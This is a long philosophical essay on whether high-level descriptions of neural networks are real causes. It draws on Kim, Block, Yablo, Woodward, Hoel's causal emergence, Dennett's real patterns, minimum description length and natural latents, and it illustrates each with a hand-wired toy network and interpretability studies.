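The same argument applies one level down. An activation of 1 is a pattern of bits in a computer, and the bits are charges in transistors. Different machines can store the number in different formats, so an activation is not identical to any one pattern of charges, just as "the first pair differs" is not identical to 1 0. If the activations exclude the difference as a cause, the charges should exclude the activations, and so on at each lower level.

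Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, argues that this consequence refutes the exclusion principle. It is hard to believe that there are no mental, physiological or molecular causes. It is also an open question in physics whether there is a bottom level. If there isn't, the exclusion principle implies that every cause loses its powers to something below it, so nothing causes anything. Block imagines a lawyer for tobacco and asbestos companies who argues that it is therefore an open question whether cancer ever kills anyone. We should reject the lawyer's argument, and Block thinks we should reject the exclusion principle with it. He also criticises the idea that there is a fixed amount of causal work and the physical cause does 100% of it. If there are causal laws at several levels, their contributions don't add up in this way.

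Kim anticipated the problem in 1998 and gave two answers. The first is that a property and the properties it supervenes on belong to the same object, and therefore to the same level. Socrates's goodness supervenes on his honesty and courage, which are also properties of Socrates, so causal powers don't drain from people to atoms. Block replied that they could still drain from Socrates's mental properties to his neural properties, and from there to his atomic ones. Kim accepted that this problem remained.

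His second answer is that some high-level properties are arrangements of smaller parts. If water is H2O, then water and H2O can't be competing causes, and the arrangement can have effects that none of its parts has alone. An activation would likewise keep its causal powers if it were identical to an arrangement of charges. Kim discussed the objection further in *Blocking Causal Drainage and Other Maintenance Chores with Mental Causation* (2003), which also offers a slightly reformulated argument.

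Block doubts that there are enough identities to stop causal powers from draining to lower levels. Diamond is a crystal and glass is not, yet both can be rigid, and the same laws of motion apply to both while they remain rigid. Kim usually responds to such cases by splitting the property, here into rigidity in crystals and rigidity in glass. For a network, he would have to treat an activation of 1 as a different property on each type of chip, even though the network does the same thing with it on each.

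Whichever side of this debate is right, the argument gives no reason to prefer a description of the network in terms of neurons to one in terms of matching pairs. If higher-level properties are not identical to physical ones, the argument counts equally against neurons, directions, features and algorithms, and leaves causes only in fundamental physics. If they can be identical, the argument may not count against the algorithm either. When each input is 0 or 1, "the first pair differs" is true exactly when the first two activations add up to 1, and the second layer computes that sum. A defender of the algorithm could say that the difference is this property of the activations.

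Kim is right, however, that no experiment could reveal an influence of the pair beyond that of the activations, because the only way to set "the first pair differs" inside the network is to overwrite some activations. Experiments can still reveal which differences between activations matter.

### Causes as difference-makers

Several philosophers therefore define causes by the difference they make. Stephen Yablo's example in *Mental Causation* (1992) is a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. It pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's scarlet colour is enough to make it peck, but any other shade of red would have worked too, so Yablo says the cause is the triangle's being red. "Coloured" would be too general, because the pigeon doesn't peck at blue. Yablo calls a cause proportional if it includes everything the effect depended on and nothing more. He also denies that red and scarlet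 compete as causes, since being scarlet is a way of being red.

In the first layer of the hand-wired network, "match" has only one reachable pattern when each input is 0 or 1, so "differ" is the better test case. On the input 1 0 0 0, the first two units hold 1 and 0, and the answer is no. The answer would still be no if they held 0 and 1, but yes if they held 0 and 0. With the second pair fixed, the proportional cause is therefore that the first pair differs, and the exact pattern 1 0 is too specific.

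If we also let the second pair vary, the proportional cause becomes "exactly one pair differs", because the answer would still be no if only the second pair differed. This is the grouping by final answer again, which leaves out the computation. Eberhardt and Lee (2022) explain in *Causal Emergence* why the choice of effect matters. A proportional cause is the coarsest one that makes all finer detail irrelevant to the effect, so a finer effect requires a finer cause. Predicting exactly where a football will enter the goal requires precise details of the kick, but a goalkeeper who only wants to know whether to dive left or right needs far fewer.

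If the effect is the state of the whole second layer, the proportional cause is the combination of the two match values, which is the same grouping that closure supported. Proportionality therefore also counts against the sliced description, which distinguishes 1 0 from 0 1.

Christian List and Peter Menzies applied difference-making to Kim's principle in *Nonreductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009). On their account, a property causes an effect if the effect occurs in the nearest situations where the property is present and doesn't occur in the nearest situations where it is absent. When a high-level property passes this test, the low-level state that realizes it fails if the effect still occurs in some of the nearest situations without that exact state. The high-level property then excludes its realizer as a cause, which is the opposite of what Kim argued.

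Whether this happens in the network depends on what counts as near. Suppose each input is 0 or 1, and we measure nearness by how many inputs change. In 1 0 0 0, changing either of the first two inputs makes them match and changes the answer to yes, while getting from 1 0 to 0 1 takes two changes. The nearest situations without the pattern 1 0 therefore all have a different answer, so both the pattern and the difference count as causes.

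Now suppose the items can be any numbers from 0 to 1, and the input is 0.8, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5. The first unit holds 0.5 and the output is 0.005, meaning no. If the first item were 0.81, the unit would hold 0.51 and the output would be 0.0051, which still means no. A smaller change would also leave the answer unchanged. The difference between the items is therefore a cause of the answer, but the exact activation is not. List and Menzies conclude that whether exclusion holds, and in which direction, varies from case to case.

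James Woodward's test is conditional irrelevance. Low-level details are conditionally irrelevant to an effect if they can change it, but can no longer do so once we fix the high-level variables. This test doesn't depend on nearness. In the hand-wired network with inputs of 0 and 1, whatever the second pair is, changing the first two units from 1 0 to 0 0 always changes the answer, while changing them from 1 0 to 0 1 never does. So once we fix that the first two units differ, it is irrelevant to the answer whether they are 1 0 or 0 1.

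The result is only approximate for real-valued inputs. If the items in the first pair differ by 0.5 and those in the second by 0.002, the output is 0.498 − 0.99 × 0.502, or about 0.001, so the network's answer is no although both pairs differ. If the four items are independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, this happens about 0.7% of the time. One could still ignore the sizes of the differences for most purposes, but not when explaining the network's errors.

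Conditional irrelevance shows which details we can leave out, not which we must. The sliced description also meets this condition, because its values fix every activation in the layer and leave nothing to vary, so only proportionality counts against it.

### Which alternatives count

Franklin-Hall objects to this whole approach in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's "Variables Problem"* (2016). Difference-making always involves comparing the values a variable can take, so it depends on which values those are. Suppose the pigeon's target can only be scarlet or cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet but not at cyan, and the variable includes no other shades of red, so "scarlet" is as proportional as "red" was.

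We can do the same to the network. Suppose a variable has only two values, "the first two units hold 1 0" and "the first two units hold 0 0". If the second pair matches, the network outputs "no" for the first value and "yes" for the second. The low-level description now fits the effect perfectly, so "the first pair differs" has no advantage over it. Its earlier advantage came from including 0 1 among the possible states.

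One reply is to require a variable's values to cover every possibility. A variable for the pattern 1 0 would then need a second value, "anything else", which includes both 0 0 and 0 1. Those two patterns lead to different answers, so the variable fails. This reply works better for networks than for pigeons, because the wiring and the set of inputs determine which states a layer can reach. But someone still has to choose the inputs, and if 0 1 never occurs in the test data, there is no reason to prefer "differs" to 1 0.

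Franklin-Hall thinks that loosening the restrictions on variables creates the opposite problem, because it allows explanations so abstract that they are almost empty. "Exactly one pair differs" is already close to this, and "the layer is in a state that leads to no" is worse. Thomas Blanchard replied in 2020 that the purpose of a causal explanation, which is to identify changes that would have altered the outcome, limits both how abstract and how detailed it should be. We can't work out from "leads to no" which units to overwrite. We can from a list of exact activations, but the list doesn't show that many other changes would have worked. "The first pair differs and the second matches" avoids both problems.

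Woodward has also proposed standards for choosing variables, such as preferring those we can set independently of one another. "First pair matches" and "second pair matches" meet this standard, since any combination of the two is possible. "Exactly one pair differs" and "exactly one item is 1" do not, because the second can't be true unless the first is. But both replies still leave us with the choice that Franklin-Hall identified. They give reasons for making it one way, mostly reasons that matter to someone who wants to control the network.

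### Effective information

Erik Hoel has tried to replace such judgements with a calculation. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, measures the strength of a system's causal relationships by its effective information. We set the system to each of its n states equally often and ask how much its state tells us about the next one:

EI = (1/n) × the sum over all states i of D(next state after i ‖ average next state),

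where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure in bits of how far one probability distribution is from another. Hoel calls it causal emergence when a coarse-graining has more effective information than the system it summarises.

For example, a system might have four states. From any of the first three, it moves to each of those three with probability 1/3. If it is in the fourth, it stays there.

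1. If we start in each state equally often, the next state is also equally likely to be any of the four.
2. After one of the first three states, the possible next states have probability 1/3 instead of the average 1/4, so the divergence is log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits.
3. After the fourth state, the next state is certain instead of having probability 1/4, so the divergence is log₂ 4, or 2 bits.
4. The average is (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4 = 0.81 bits.

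Merging the first three states into one group gives the system two high-level states, and it always stays in the one it is in. Each state therefore fully determines the next, and the effective information is 1 bit, which is 0.19 bits more than that of the fine-grained description.

Hoel explains the result by splitting effective information into factors:

EI = log₂ n × (determinism − degeneracy).

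Determinism is high if each state leads reliably to a particular next state, and degeneracy is high if many states lead to the same one. The four-state description could carry at most 2 bits, but its determinism is only 0.41, and its degeneracy is 0. The two-state description could carry at most 1 bit, and it reaches that maximum. Hoel compares a good coarse-graining to an error-correcting code, which sends fewer distinct messages but transmits them more reliably through a noisy channel. The difference grows with the number of wandering states. If 999 states wander and one stays put, the low level has only about 0.01 bits, and the high level still has 1.

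### Where the extra information comes from

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, Aaronson traces the gain to a "normalization issue". The full state of a system determines its high-level state, so the full state can't be worse for predicting what happens next. It seems worse here because Hoel uses different starting probabilities at the two levels. At the low level, each of the four states has weight 1/4, so the three wandering states together have weight 3/4, but at the high level their group has weight 1/2.

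To make the comparison fair, we can give the four states the weights 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2. The next state then has these same probabilities, with an uncertainty of 1.79 bits. Knowing the present state leaves log₂ 3 bits of uncertainty half the time and none otherwise, or 0.79 bits on average. The present state therefore gives 1 bit of information about the next one, exactly as much as the high-level state does. We can also make the comparison fair in the other direction, by giving the two groups the weights 3/4 and 1/4:

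| Weights | Four states | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for each state | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Equal for each group | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Neither level wins in either row. The emergence came from comparing the top left of the table with the bottom right.

Hoel replied in *a primer on causal emergence* that Aaronson had misunderstood the theory. Hoel later defended equal weights at each level, arguing that one should be able to study a high-level cause without counting its realizations. Someone measuring how well a switch controls a lamp doesn't first weight "on" and "off" by the number of atomic arrangements that produce each. This is a good reason to use equal weights at the high level, but it doesn't show that the low level lacks information, because the same weights also raise the low-level figure to 1 bit.

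The hand-wired network gives a similar result when we calculate how much information its first layer carries about its second. If we weight the nine reachable states of the first layer equally, we get 1.84 bits. If we weight the four combinations of match values equally, we get 2 bits, which looks like causal emergence. The gain disappears if we weight the nine states by how often they occur when all sixteen inputs are equally likely. Each combination of match values then occurs a quarter of the time, so the nine states also give 2 bits.

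Eberhardt and Lee raise two further problems. First, effective information can favour merging states that behave quite differently. In one of their three-state examples, the first state leads to the second with probability 0.1, while the second leads to itself with probability 0.5. Merging these two states raises effective information from 0.6787 to 0.6788 bits, so Hoel's rule merges them. Second, an intervention on the merged state is ambiguous, as an intervention on total cholesterol is, and Hoel's method averages over the two states.

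The choice of time step also matters. In another example, the rule merges two states when applied one step ahead, but none when applied two steps ahead. A method like this might find different variables in a network depending on whether the investigator compares neighbouring layers or skips a layer. Eberhardt and Lee conclude that such descriptions partly reflect how an investigator samples the system.

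### Hoel's revised score

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, drops the factor for the number of states. The new score is

determinism + specificity − 1,

where specificity is 1 minus degeneracy. It equals the effective information divided by the maximum possible for that number of states. In the four-state example, the score is 0.41 at the low level. It rises to 0.58 if we merge two of the three wandering states and to 1 if we merge all three.

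In the first version of Hoel's theory, only the level with the most effective information counted, so a high level could exclude the low one. The new version divides the credit among the levels. The low level gets 0.41, the first merger gets 0.17 and the second gets 0.42. A level that adds nothing to the score gets no credit, even if it is a perfectly closed description.

Hoel says that the gains no longer depend on equal weights, and this is true in the four-state example, where the score still rises from 0.5 to 1 with weights of 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2. But the information is 1 bit at both levels. The score doubles because it divides that bit by the most the states could carry, which is 2 bits for four states and 1 bit for two. It therefore measures how fully a description uses its states. This may still matter to someone who thinks that a cause should guarantee its effect. No wandering state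 guarantees a particular next state, but being in the group of wandering states guarantees that the system stays in the group. A sceptic can answer that this is easier to guarantee because it is a less specific effect.

*Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) tested more than a dozen other measures, and all showed emergence in a model system with very uncertain transitions, largely regardless of how the researchers weighted the interventions. This is weaker evidence than a dozen independent confirmations would be, because the measures all depend on the same two properties, whether the cause is sufficient for the effect and whether it is necessary. *Engineering Emergence* (2025) notes that calculating the score still requires choosing a distribution over causes.

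Researchers have applied causal emergence to cellular automata, brain scans and gene networks. They have also trained neural networks to detect it in other systems, but this doesn't show how the networks themselves work. Marrow, Michaud and Hoel came closer to the present question in 2020, when they measured effective information between the layers of small neural networks during training. They tracked how the layers' causal structure changed but did not test rival algorithms.

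The score is also hard to use on large models. Hoel acknowledges that emergence vanishes if every low-level state has its own unique successor. When a trained network runs without randomness, its reachable states meet this condition if different inputs stay distinct in every layer, as they seem to in transformers. The raw activations then already get the maximum score, so no coarse-graining can improve on it. One could avoid this by first rounding the activations or grouping the outputs, but that would mean choosing a coarse-graining before searching for one.

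### When the maximum is unique

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, point out that maximizing an agreed score selects a single coarse-graining only if no other reaches the same maximum. Even then, the result depends on the chosen score and on which coarse-grainings the researchers allowed. The best candidate may also be no improvement on the low-level description, so finding it does not by itself show emergence.

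The first layer of the hand-wired network has nine reachable states, which can be grouped in 21,147 ways. When every group is given equal weight, only the grouping by the two match values reaches the maximum of 2 bits of information about the second layer. This agrees with the result from closure.

If we measure information about the final answer instead, the maximum is 1 bit, and 266 groupings reach it. A grouping reaches it if it keeps "yes" states apart from "no" states and has as many "yes" groups as "no" groups. The match values are among the 266, but so is the grouping that records only the answer. Hoel's 2025 rule for ties is to prefer the candidate that merges the least. This rule would leave ten groupings, each merging just two of the nine states, and exclude the match values.

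## Whether the description is shorter and predicts more

Anyone with the full list of weights can compute every output of a network, so a high-level description has to offer something the list doesn't. It can be shorter than a record of what the network does, and it can help people predict what the network will do on untried inputs. Daniel Dennett used these two advantages as a test of whether a pattern is real.

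### Dennett's real patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, asks whether beliefs are real or only a convenient way of talking about people. He starts with a simpler case, six rectangles of 900 black or white dots each. The same program printed all six by repeating ten black dots and ten white dots to make five black bars, then adding random noise. In one rectangle the bars are almost perfect, and in another the noise hides them completely.

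Sending someone a rectangle of 900 black or white dots one dot at a time takes 900 bits. Sending "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for these dots" takes far fewer, as long as there are few exceptions. For the noisiest rectangle, the list of exceptions is so long that this description saves no bits. By Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody ever thinks of that description. Naming the rectangles A to F and sending a single letter doesn't count as a more efficient description, because a system with a name for every possible rectangle of 900 dots would need names 900 bits long.

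Dennett also expects a real pattern to help people predict the next dot. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) separately requires a description to compress the data and to predict existing or future data clearly better than chance.

The hand-wired network shows why the amount of data matters. When the inputs are 0s and 1s, a list of its sixteen answers takes only 16 bits, and it would be hard to state any useful rule in fewer. The network also answers correctly when the items are whole numbers from 0 to 9, which gives 10,000 possible inputs. The answer is yes for 82% of them, so even an efficient list of the answers takes about 6,800 bits. The rule "compare each pair, then compare the results" stays the same length.

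Real patterns can exist at several levels of the same system. Dennett's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, a computer built from these cells could play chess. We could predict its next move by applying the rule to trillions of cells, or by asking what a good chess player would do. The second method is more likely to be wrong but far faster, and the pattern it relies on is just as real.

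However, a real pattern in a system's behaviour doesn't show how the system produces it. Dennett made similar bars by a different process, scattering dots around five centres and then sharpening the edges. He thinks it can be reasonable to call both results bars, even though a close look can distinguish the two processes. Ignoring the difference is fine for predicting dots, but someone who wants to know which algorithm a network runs also needs data on its activations and its responses to interventions.

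### Two observers who both win

Dennett imagines two observers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the same data. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so his pattern is more complicated but wrong less often. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich, because his predictions take less work and he can place more bets.

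Suppose Jones is wrong 10% of the time and Brown 2%, and each bet wins or loses one dollar. Jones gains 80 cents per bet on average and Brown gains 96. If Jones places five bets in the time Brown needs for four, Jones makes $4.00 and Brown makes $3.84. Brown would be ahead if Brown calculated slightly faster.

Dennett concludes that there may be two equally real patterns in the same data, and that "nothing deeper would settle the issue" of which is correct. He goes further than the philosopher Donald Davidson, who compared rival accounts of a person's beliefs to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Readings on those scales never conflict, but Dennett's observers sometimes make opposite predictions, such as whether a woman called Ella will kill herself. A closer look just before the event would show which prediction was right. But if each observer is right in some of these disagreements, and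 neither can predict when he will be wrong, a single correct prediction doesn't make either account the true one.

Such a stalemate should be less common with neural networks than with people, because researchers can run a network as often as they like, inspect its internals whenever a prediction fails, and look for what the failures have in common. If they find a pattern, they can use it to improve the description.

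Another of Dennett's cases is harder to resolve. Two people agree about everything a machine will do but disagree about which of its outputs are errors, so they attribute different programs to it. Dennett says the question of which program it really runs has no answer. The hand-wired network with the broken unit is similar. We can say that it mistakes 0 1 for a match or that its algorithm counts 0 1 as a match, and both descriptions predict the same results for every swap.

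### Counting the bits

We can try to settle the dispute between Jones and Brown by measuring the whole length of each description, including its exceptions. For n yes-or-no data points and an error rate p, listing the exceptions takes about n × H(p) bits, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Suppose there are 900 points, and it takes 50 bits to state Jones's pattern and 300 to state Brown's:

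| | Pattern | Exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, 10% errors | 50 bits | 900 × 0.469 = 422 bits | 472 bits |
| Brown, 2% errors | 300 bits | 900 × 0.141 = 127 bits | 427 bits |

Under the principle of minimum description length, the description with the smaller total is better, so Brown's is better than Jones's by 45 bits. But the number of bits needed to state a pattern depends on the language used. If the language has no short expression for some part of Brown's pattern, stating the pattern might take another 60 bits. Brown's total would then be 487 bits, 15 more than Jones's, and Jones's description would be the better one.

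Any general-purpose programming language can run a translator for any other, so changing languages changes the length of the shortest description by no more than the length of a translator. That length is fixed, while the number of bits needed to encode the errors grows with the data. Brown's pattern saves about 0.33 bits per point, which makes up for its extra 250 bits after about 760 points. In the less convenient language, it takes about 950 points. At 900 points, the choice of language determines whether Brown's description is shorter, but at 1,000 points it is shorter in both languages.

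More data can't help us choose between two descriptions that predict equally well. The two-variable algorithm and the search for a lone mismatch both fit the hand-wired network without exceptions, so only the lengths of their rules differ. The second is shorter in a language with a basic term for "exactly one." Many disputes about networks begin when two descriptions have both passed every test. Description length is more useful for rejecting a description with many exceptions than for choosing between two that have none.

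This criterion can also favour a description that we have other reasons to reject. In the broken network, the original algorithm is wrong on a quarter of the inputs. Over 900 randomly chosen inputs, listing those errors, treated as random, would take about 730 bits. Adding "or is 0 1" to the algorithm removes the need for the list and surely takes fewer bits. Anyone who says that the network misjudges 0 1 therefore has to defend the longer total description.

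### Simplicity in practice

Researchers often use sparsity as a substitute for shortness, preferring circuits with few connections or dictionaries with few features active at once. Méloux and colleagues found that this preference did not single out one explanation in their small networks. Joshi and colleagues give a general reason to expect the same of sparse autoencoders. These are trained to reconstruct activations accurately with few active features, and several dictionaries can do this about equally well. Joshi and colleagues consider sparsity a useful preference, but say that the result can be unique only with further assumptions, for example about how much the underlying concepts vary in the data.

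Some newer methods apply description length to the weights themselves. In 2025, Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. Training makes each component as simple as possible while keeping the number of components needed for any one input small. The method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, but it required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey later developed a version that requires less computation and is less sensitive to its settings.

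A rough score of the same kind works on the first layer of the hand-wired network. A component is needed for an input if deleting the component's weights would change the layer's activations on that input. We can measure a component's complexity by the number of independent weighted sums it computes. A component made of the two units for the first pair counts as one sum, because the units compute x1 − x2 and its negative. A component made of the first and third units counts as two, x1 − x2 and x3 − x4.

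| How we split the first layer | Components needed per input, on average | Independent sums in each | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two slices | 0.875 | 2 | 1.75 |
| Four single units | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This gives a reason to reject the sliced description, even though it passed every swap test and contradicted nothing. But the pairs tie with the single units. We can break the tie by also counting the bits needed to say which components are active, since picking one of four takes 2 bits and picking one of two takes only 1. Counting those bits is reasonable, but we would be adding that rule after seeing the tie.

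Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, treat simplicity as one explanatory virtue among several and use these virtues to compare interpretability methods. They draw on four traditions in the philosophy of science, associated with Bayesian reasoning, Thomas Kuhn, David Deutsch and the search for general laws. Kuhn's list includes accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Deutsch mainly requires that a good explanation be hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would spoil it. This counts strongly against the lookup-table maps behind the triviality theorem, because we could refill the same table to suit a different algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi see particular promise in compact proofs, which use an explanation to prove how well a network performs.

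The original description of the broken network is simpler, but the amended one is more accurate, and nobody has a rule for weighing values like simplicity and accuracy against each other. Kuhn argued that scientists who share all these values can still reasonably choose different theories.

A companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), explains why compression alone isn't enough. A zip file is shorter than the original file, but it isn't obviously easier to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore add explanatory faithfulness, which requires the intermediate steps of an explanation to match the network's activations at each layer, in addition to matching its outputs. This excludes an algorithm that gets the right answers through different intermediate steps. But a complete list of the activations would match them perfectly, so faithfulness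 can't be the only standard either. Comparing a coarse variable with a layer of activations also requires a map between them, so we still have to decide which maps to allow.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard think an explanation is valuable mainly for what it predicts. They argue that if we only wanted to explain one fixed behaviour of one network, it would be hard to ask for more than a map that lets us control that behaviour. But we almost always want an explanation to help with more than this, because we see only a small sample of what a network does, we want to know how it will behave after further training, and tasks such as "summarise this text" have no exact boundary.

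This standard distinguishes between descriptions that fit the observed data equally well. Suppose we know the hand-wired network's behaviour only for items of 0 and 1. A table of its sixteen states predicts nothing about the input 3 3 7 2, while the two-variable algorithm correctly predicts "no". Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that short algorithms tend to do well by this standard because a learning system that has to generalise from limited examples may settle on the same regularities that let people state the task briefly. They cite evidence that networks sometimes replace memorised answers with a general algorithm at about the time they begin to generalise.

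But not every network will have such an algorithm. Freeborn argues that networks often have "fractured understanding", meaning they rely on many pieces that each work locally instead of a few general principles. The description that best predicts such a network would be a patchwork, and a tidy algorithm would be a worse description.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing a model's mechanism helps predict its behaviour. They mainly used the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks: completing a sentence with the right name, judging whether a price lies between two limits, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions and following an instruction. For each task, they took a high-level description from earlier research and changed the prompts in two ways that should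 make no difference to someone who understands the task, such as replacing dollars with lira or adding typing errors. The model's accuracy fell in all ten altered settings, and they tried to predict which answers would be wrong.

Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, works like this:

1. Use distributed alignment search on ordinary prompts to find where the model carries a variable of the algorithm.
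2. Run the model on an altered prompt and record the activations at that location.
3. Copy these activations into runs on several ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly.
4. Check how often the outputs match what the algorithm predicts for the copied value. The more often they match, the more likely it is that the model answered the altered prompt correctly.

The idea is that a model will probably answer an unfamiliar question correctly if it has translated the question into the form it normally uses. For comparison, Huang and colleagues tried the model's own confidence in its answer and probes trained to recognise correct answers from activations. They scored each method by how often it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so that guessing gives 0.5. Four of the ten settings show the range of results, with the best version of the confidence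 score in each:

| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe at the end of the prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, different currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names, different language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Facts, different worked examples | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions, distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

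Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten settings, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. A probe that hasn't been causally tested can fail when the prompts change. On the price task, the probe scored 0.955 on ordinary prompts, better than counterfactual simulation at 0.907, but dropped to 0.627 when the currency changed. It had probably learned a sign of correctness that was specific to the original prompts.

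The advantage was smallest on ordinary exam questions, where researchers knew least about the mechanism. Confidence scored 0.810 on these questions, and counterfactual simulation scored 0.785. Huang and colleagues think this is because the questions cover many subjects and share little beyond their multiple-choice format, so the high-level description leaves out most of what the network does to answer them.

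The study also shows that locations with similar IIA can differ in how well they predict whether the model answers correctly. Locations with higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but the relationship disappeared as IIA approached 100%. Some locations in early layers had high IIA but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes those values easily whether or not its final answer is correct. Huang and colleagues suggest preferring the more predictive of two locations with similar IIA. This makes sense for monitoring a model, but the less predictive location may still be a real, earlier step in the same computation.

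This is good evidence that a causal description can help predict a network's behavior on new inputs. It is weaker evidence that the description is the only correct one, because the study tested only one algorithm for each task. The study also did not test predictions about further training, which are the other half of Geiger, Harding and Icard's argument.

### When a claim should carry over

Joshi and colleagues ask what kind of evidence would justify expecting a claim to hold in new conditions. They use Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, which has three rungs. Evidence from one rung doesn't by itself support claims on a higher one. They illustrate it with a model that refuses harmful requests:

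| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Some activations predict refusal | One can read refusal from this layer | Whether the layer produces refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change works on the prompts tested | Whether this is the only mechanism, or works against new attacks |
| For one particular prompt, a certain change would have caused refusal | A claim about that run | Other prompts, without a model of the underlying causes |

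The evidence also has to rule out other explanations that fit the same data but make different predictions on other data. Suppose sentiment and topic always change together in a researcher's example texts. A direction found from these examples may represent sentiment, topic or a mixture, and all three possibilities predict the same results on them. Their predictions will differ for a cheerful text about a gloomy topic. The researcher can spot this risk in advance by checking whether sentiment and topic ever vary separately in the examples.

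Joshi and colleagues use this argument against a purely pragmatic approach, which judges interpretability by success on practical test tasks. Success on such a task supports a wider claim only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail in the cases that matter. They point out that edits to a model's stored facts can fail when someone rephrases the question, and that probes can fail when the data change. A pragmatist can respond by choosing more varied test tasks, which is often the most practical solution, but deciding which variations to include requires some idea of the alternative explanations.

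### Would independent observers find the same variables?

If observers with different purposes all ended up with the same variables, this would be a reason to think that the variables are not just a matter of taste. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when this must happen. Two observers, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same two observable things, X1 and X2. Each explains the connection between them with variables that neither can observe directly, called latent variables. The theorem has three conditions:

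1. **Agreement.** Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to all combinations of X1 and X2.
2. **Mediation.** Each observer's latent variable accounts for the whole connection. Once we know its value, learning X1 tells us nothing more about X2.
3. **Redundancy.** We can work out Alice's latent variable from X1 alone, and also from X2 alone.

Suppose the first two conditions hold. Alice can then be certain that Bob's latent variable determines hers, whichever variable he uses, if and only if hers also meets the third condition. Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a natural latent. If both observers have natural latents, each latent determines the other, so the two differ only in notation.

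In outline, the proof starts from the fact that Bob's variable accounts for the whole connection between X1 and X2. His variable must therefore contain everything they have in common, including Alice's variable, which she can read from either one. Conversely, Bob could use X1 itself as his latent variable, because once X1 is known, there is nothing more to learn from it about X2. Alice's guarantee covers that choice only if X1 determines her variable. By the same reasoning, X2 must determine it too.

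Temperature is the standard example. We can work out the temperature of a gas in equilibrium from any sizeable part of it, and once we know the temperature, the detailed state of one part barely helps us predict the state of a distant part. The theorem's conditions hold only approximately here, but the theorem allows for small errors. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias flipped in two batches of 1,000. The batches are related only through the bias. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether heads or tails came up more often in the first. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

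The theorem also applies to the hand-wired network. With inputs of 0 and 1, let X1 be the state of the first layer and X2 the state of the second. We can read the two match values from either layer. Together they determine the second layer, so once we have them, knowing the first layer doesn't help us predict the second. The match values are therefore a natural latent. Any variables that fully explain the connection between the layers must determine the match values, and the variables of the sliced description do.

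This result is less impressive than it looks, because when one layer completely determines the next, the only natural latent between them is the full state of the later layer, apart from relabeling. That state looks like a good high-level description here because the second layer has just four reachable states. If different inputs produce different states in every layer, as seems to happen in transformers, the natural latent identifies the entire input and simplifies nothing. Researchers would then have to choose other observables, and the result depends on that choice. For example, if X1 is the two units for the first pair, X2 is the two units for the second, and all sixteen inputs are equally likely, then X1 and X2 are independent, so the natural latent is a constant and carries no information.

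The theorem has other limits. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that a natural latent doesn't always exist. An exact one requires a quantity that can be calculated from either X1 or X2 and accounts for all the statistical dependence between them. The theorem also guarantees only that Bob's variable determines Alice's, not that the translation is simple, so the translation might be as complicated as the maps that make almost any algorithm fit. And the conditions concern probabilities, not interventions, so the network may not use the natural latent.

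The theorem also doesn't prove that observers will look for natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect that they will: a natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for the whole connection, so a system with limited capacity benefits from using it. They also cite evidence that different neural networks develop similar internal representations, but this convergence is often partial. When Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on Llama 3 8B from different random seeds, only about 30% of the features were shared.

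### Whose predictions?

A sceptic can object that all these standards depend on what someone wants to predict. People choose which data to describe, which language to use, how heavily to penalise errors and which new inputs matter. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept much of this and say that good explanations suit the goals, interests and limitations of the people who use them.

But interests don't determine whether a prediction comes true. Dennett compares everyday psychology with astrology, which also offers an elaborate system of patterns. People have made money by selling astrological predictions, he notes, but nobody has gotten rich by betting on them. A popular description of a network can also predict poorly.

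Interests also make no difference when one description is better in every respect that anyone cares about. Suppose a third observer has a pattern that takes 400 bits and is wrong 5% of the time. Brown's pattern is shorter, even with the extra 60 bits for the less convenient language, and it is wrong less often, so nobody who cares only about brevity and accuracy has a reason to prefer the third pattern. Choosing between Jones's pattern and Brown's does depend on how one values brevity against accuracy, but this choice arises only after the data have eliminated many other patterns.

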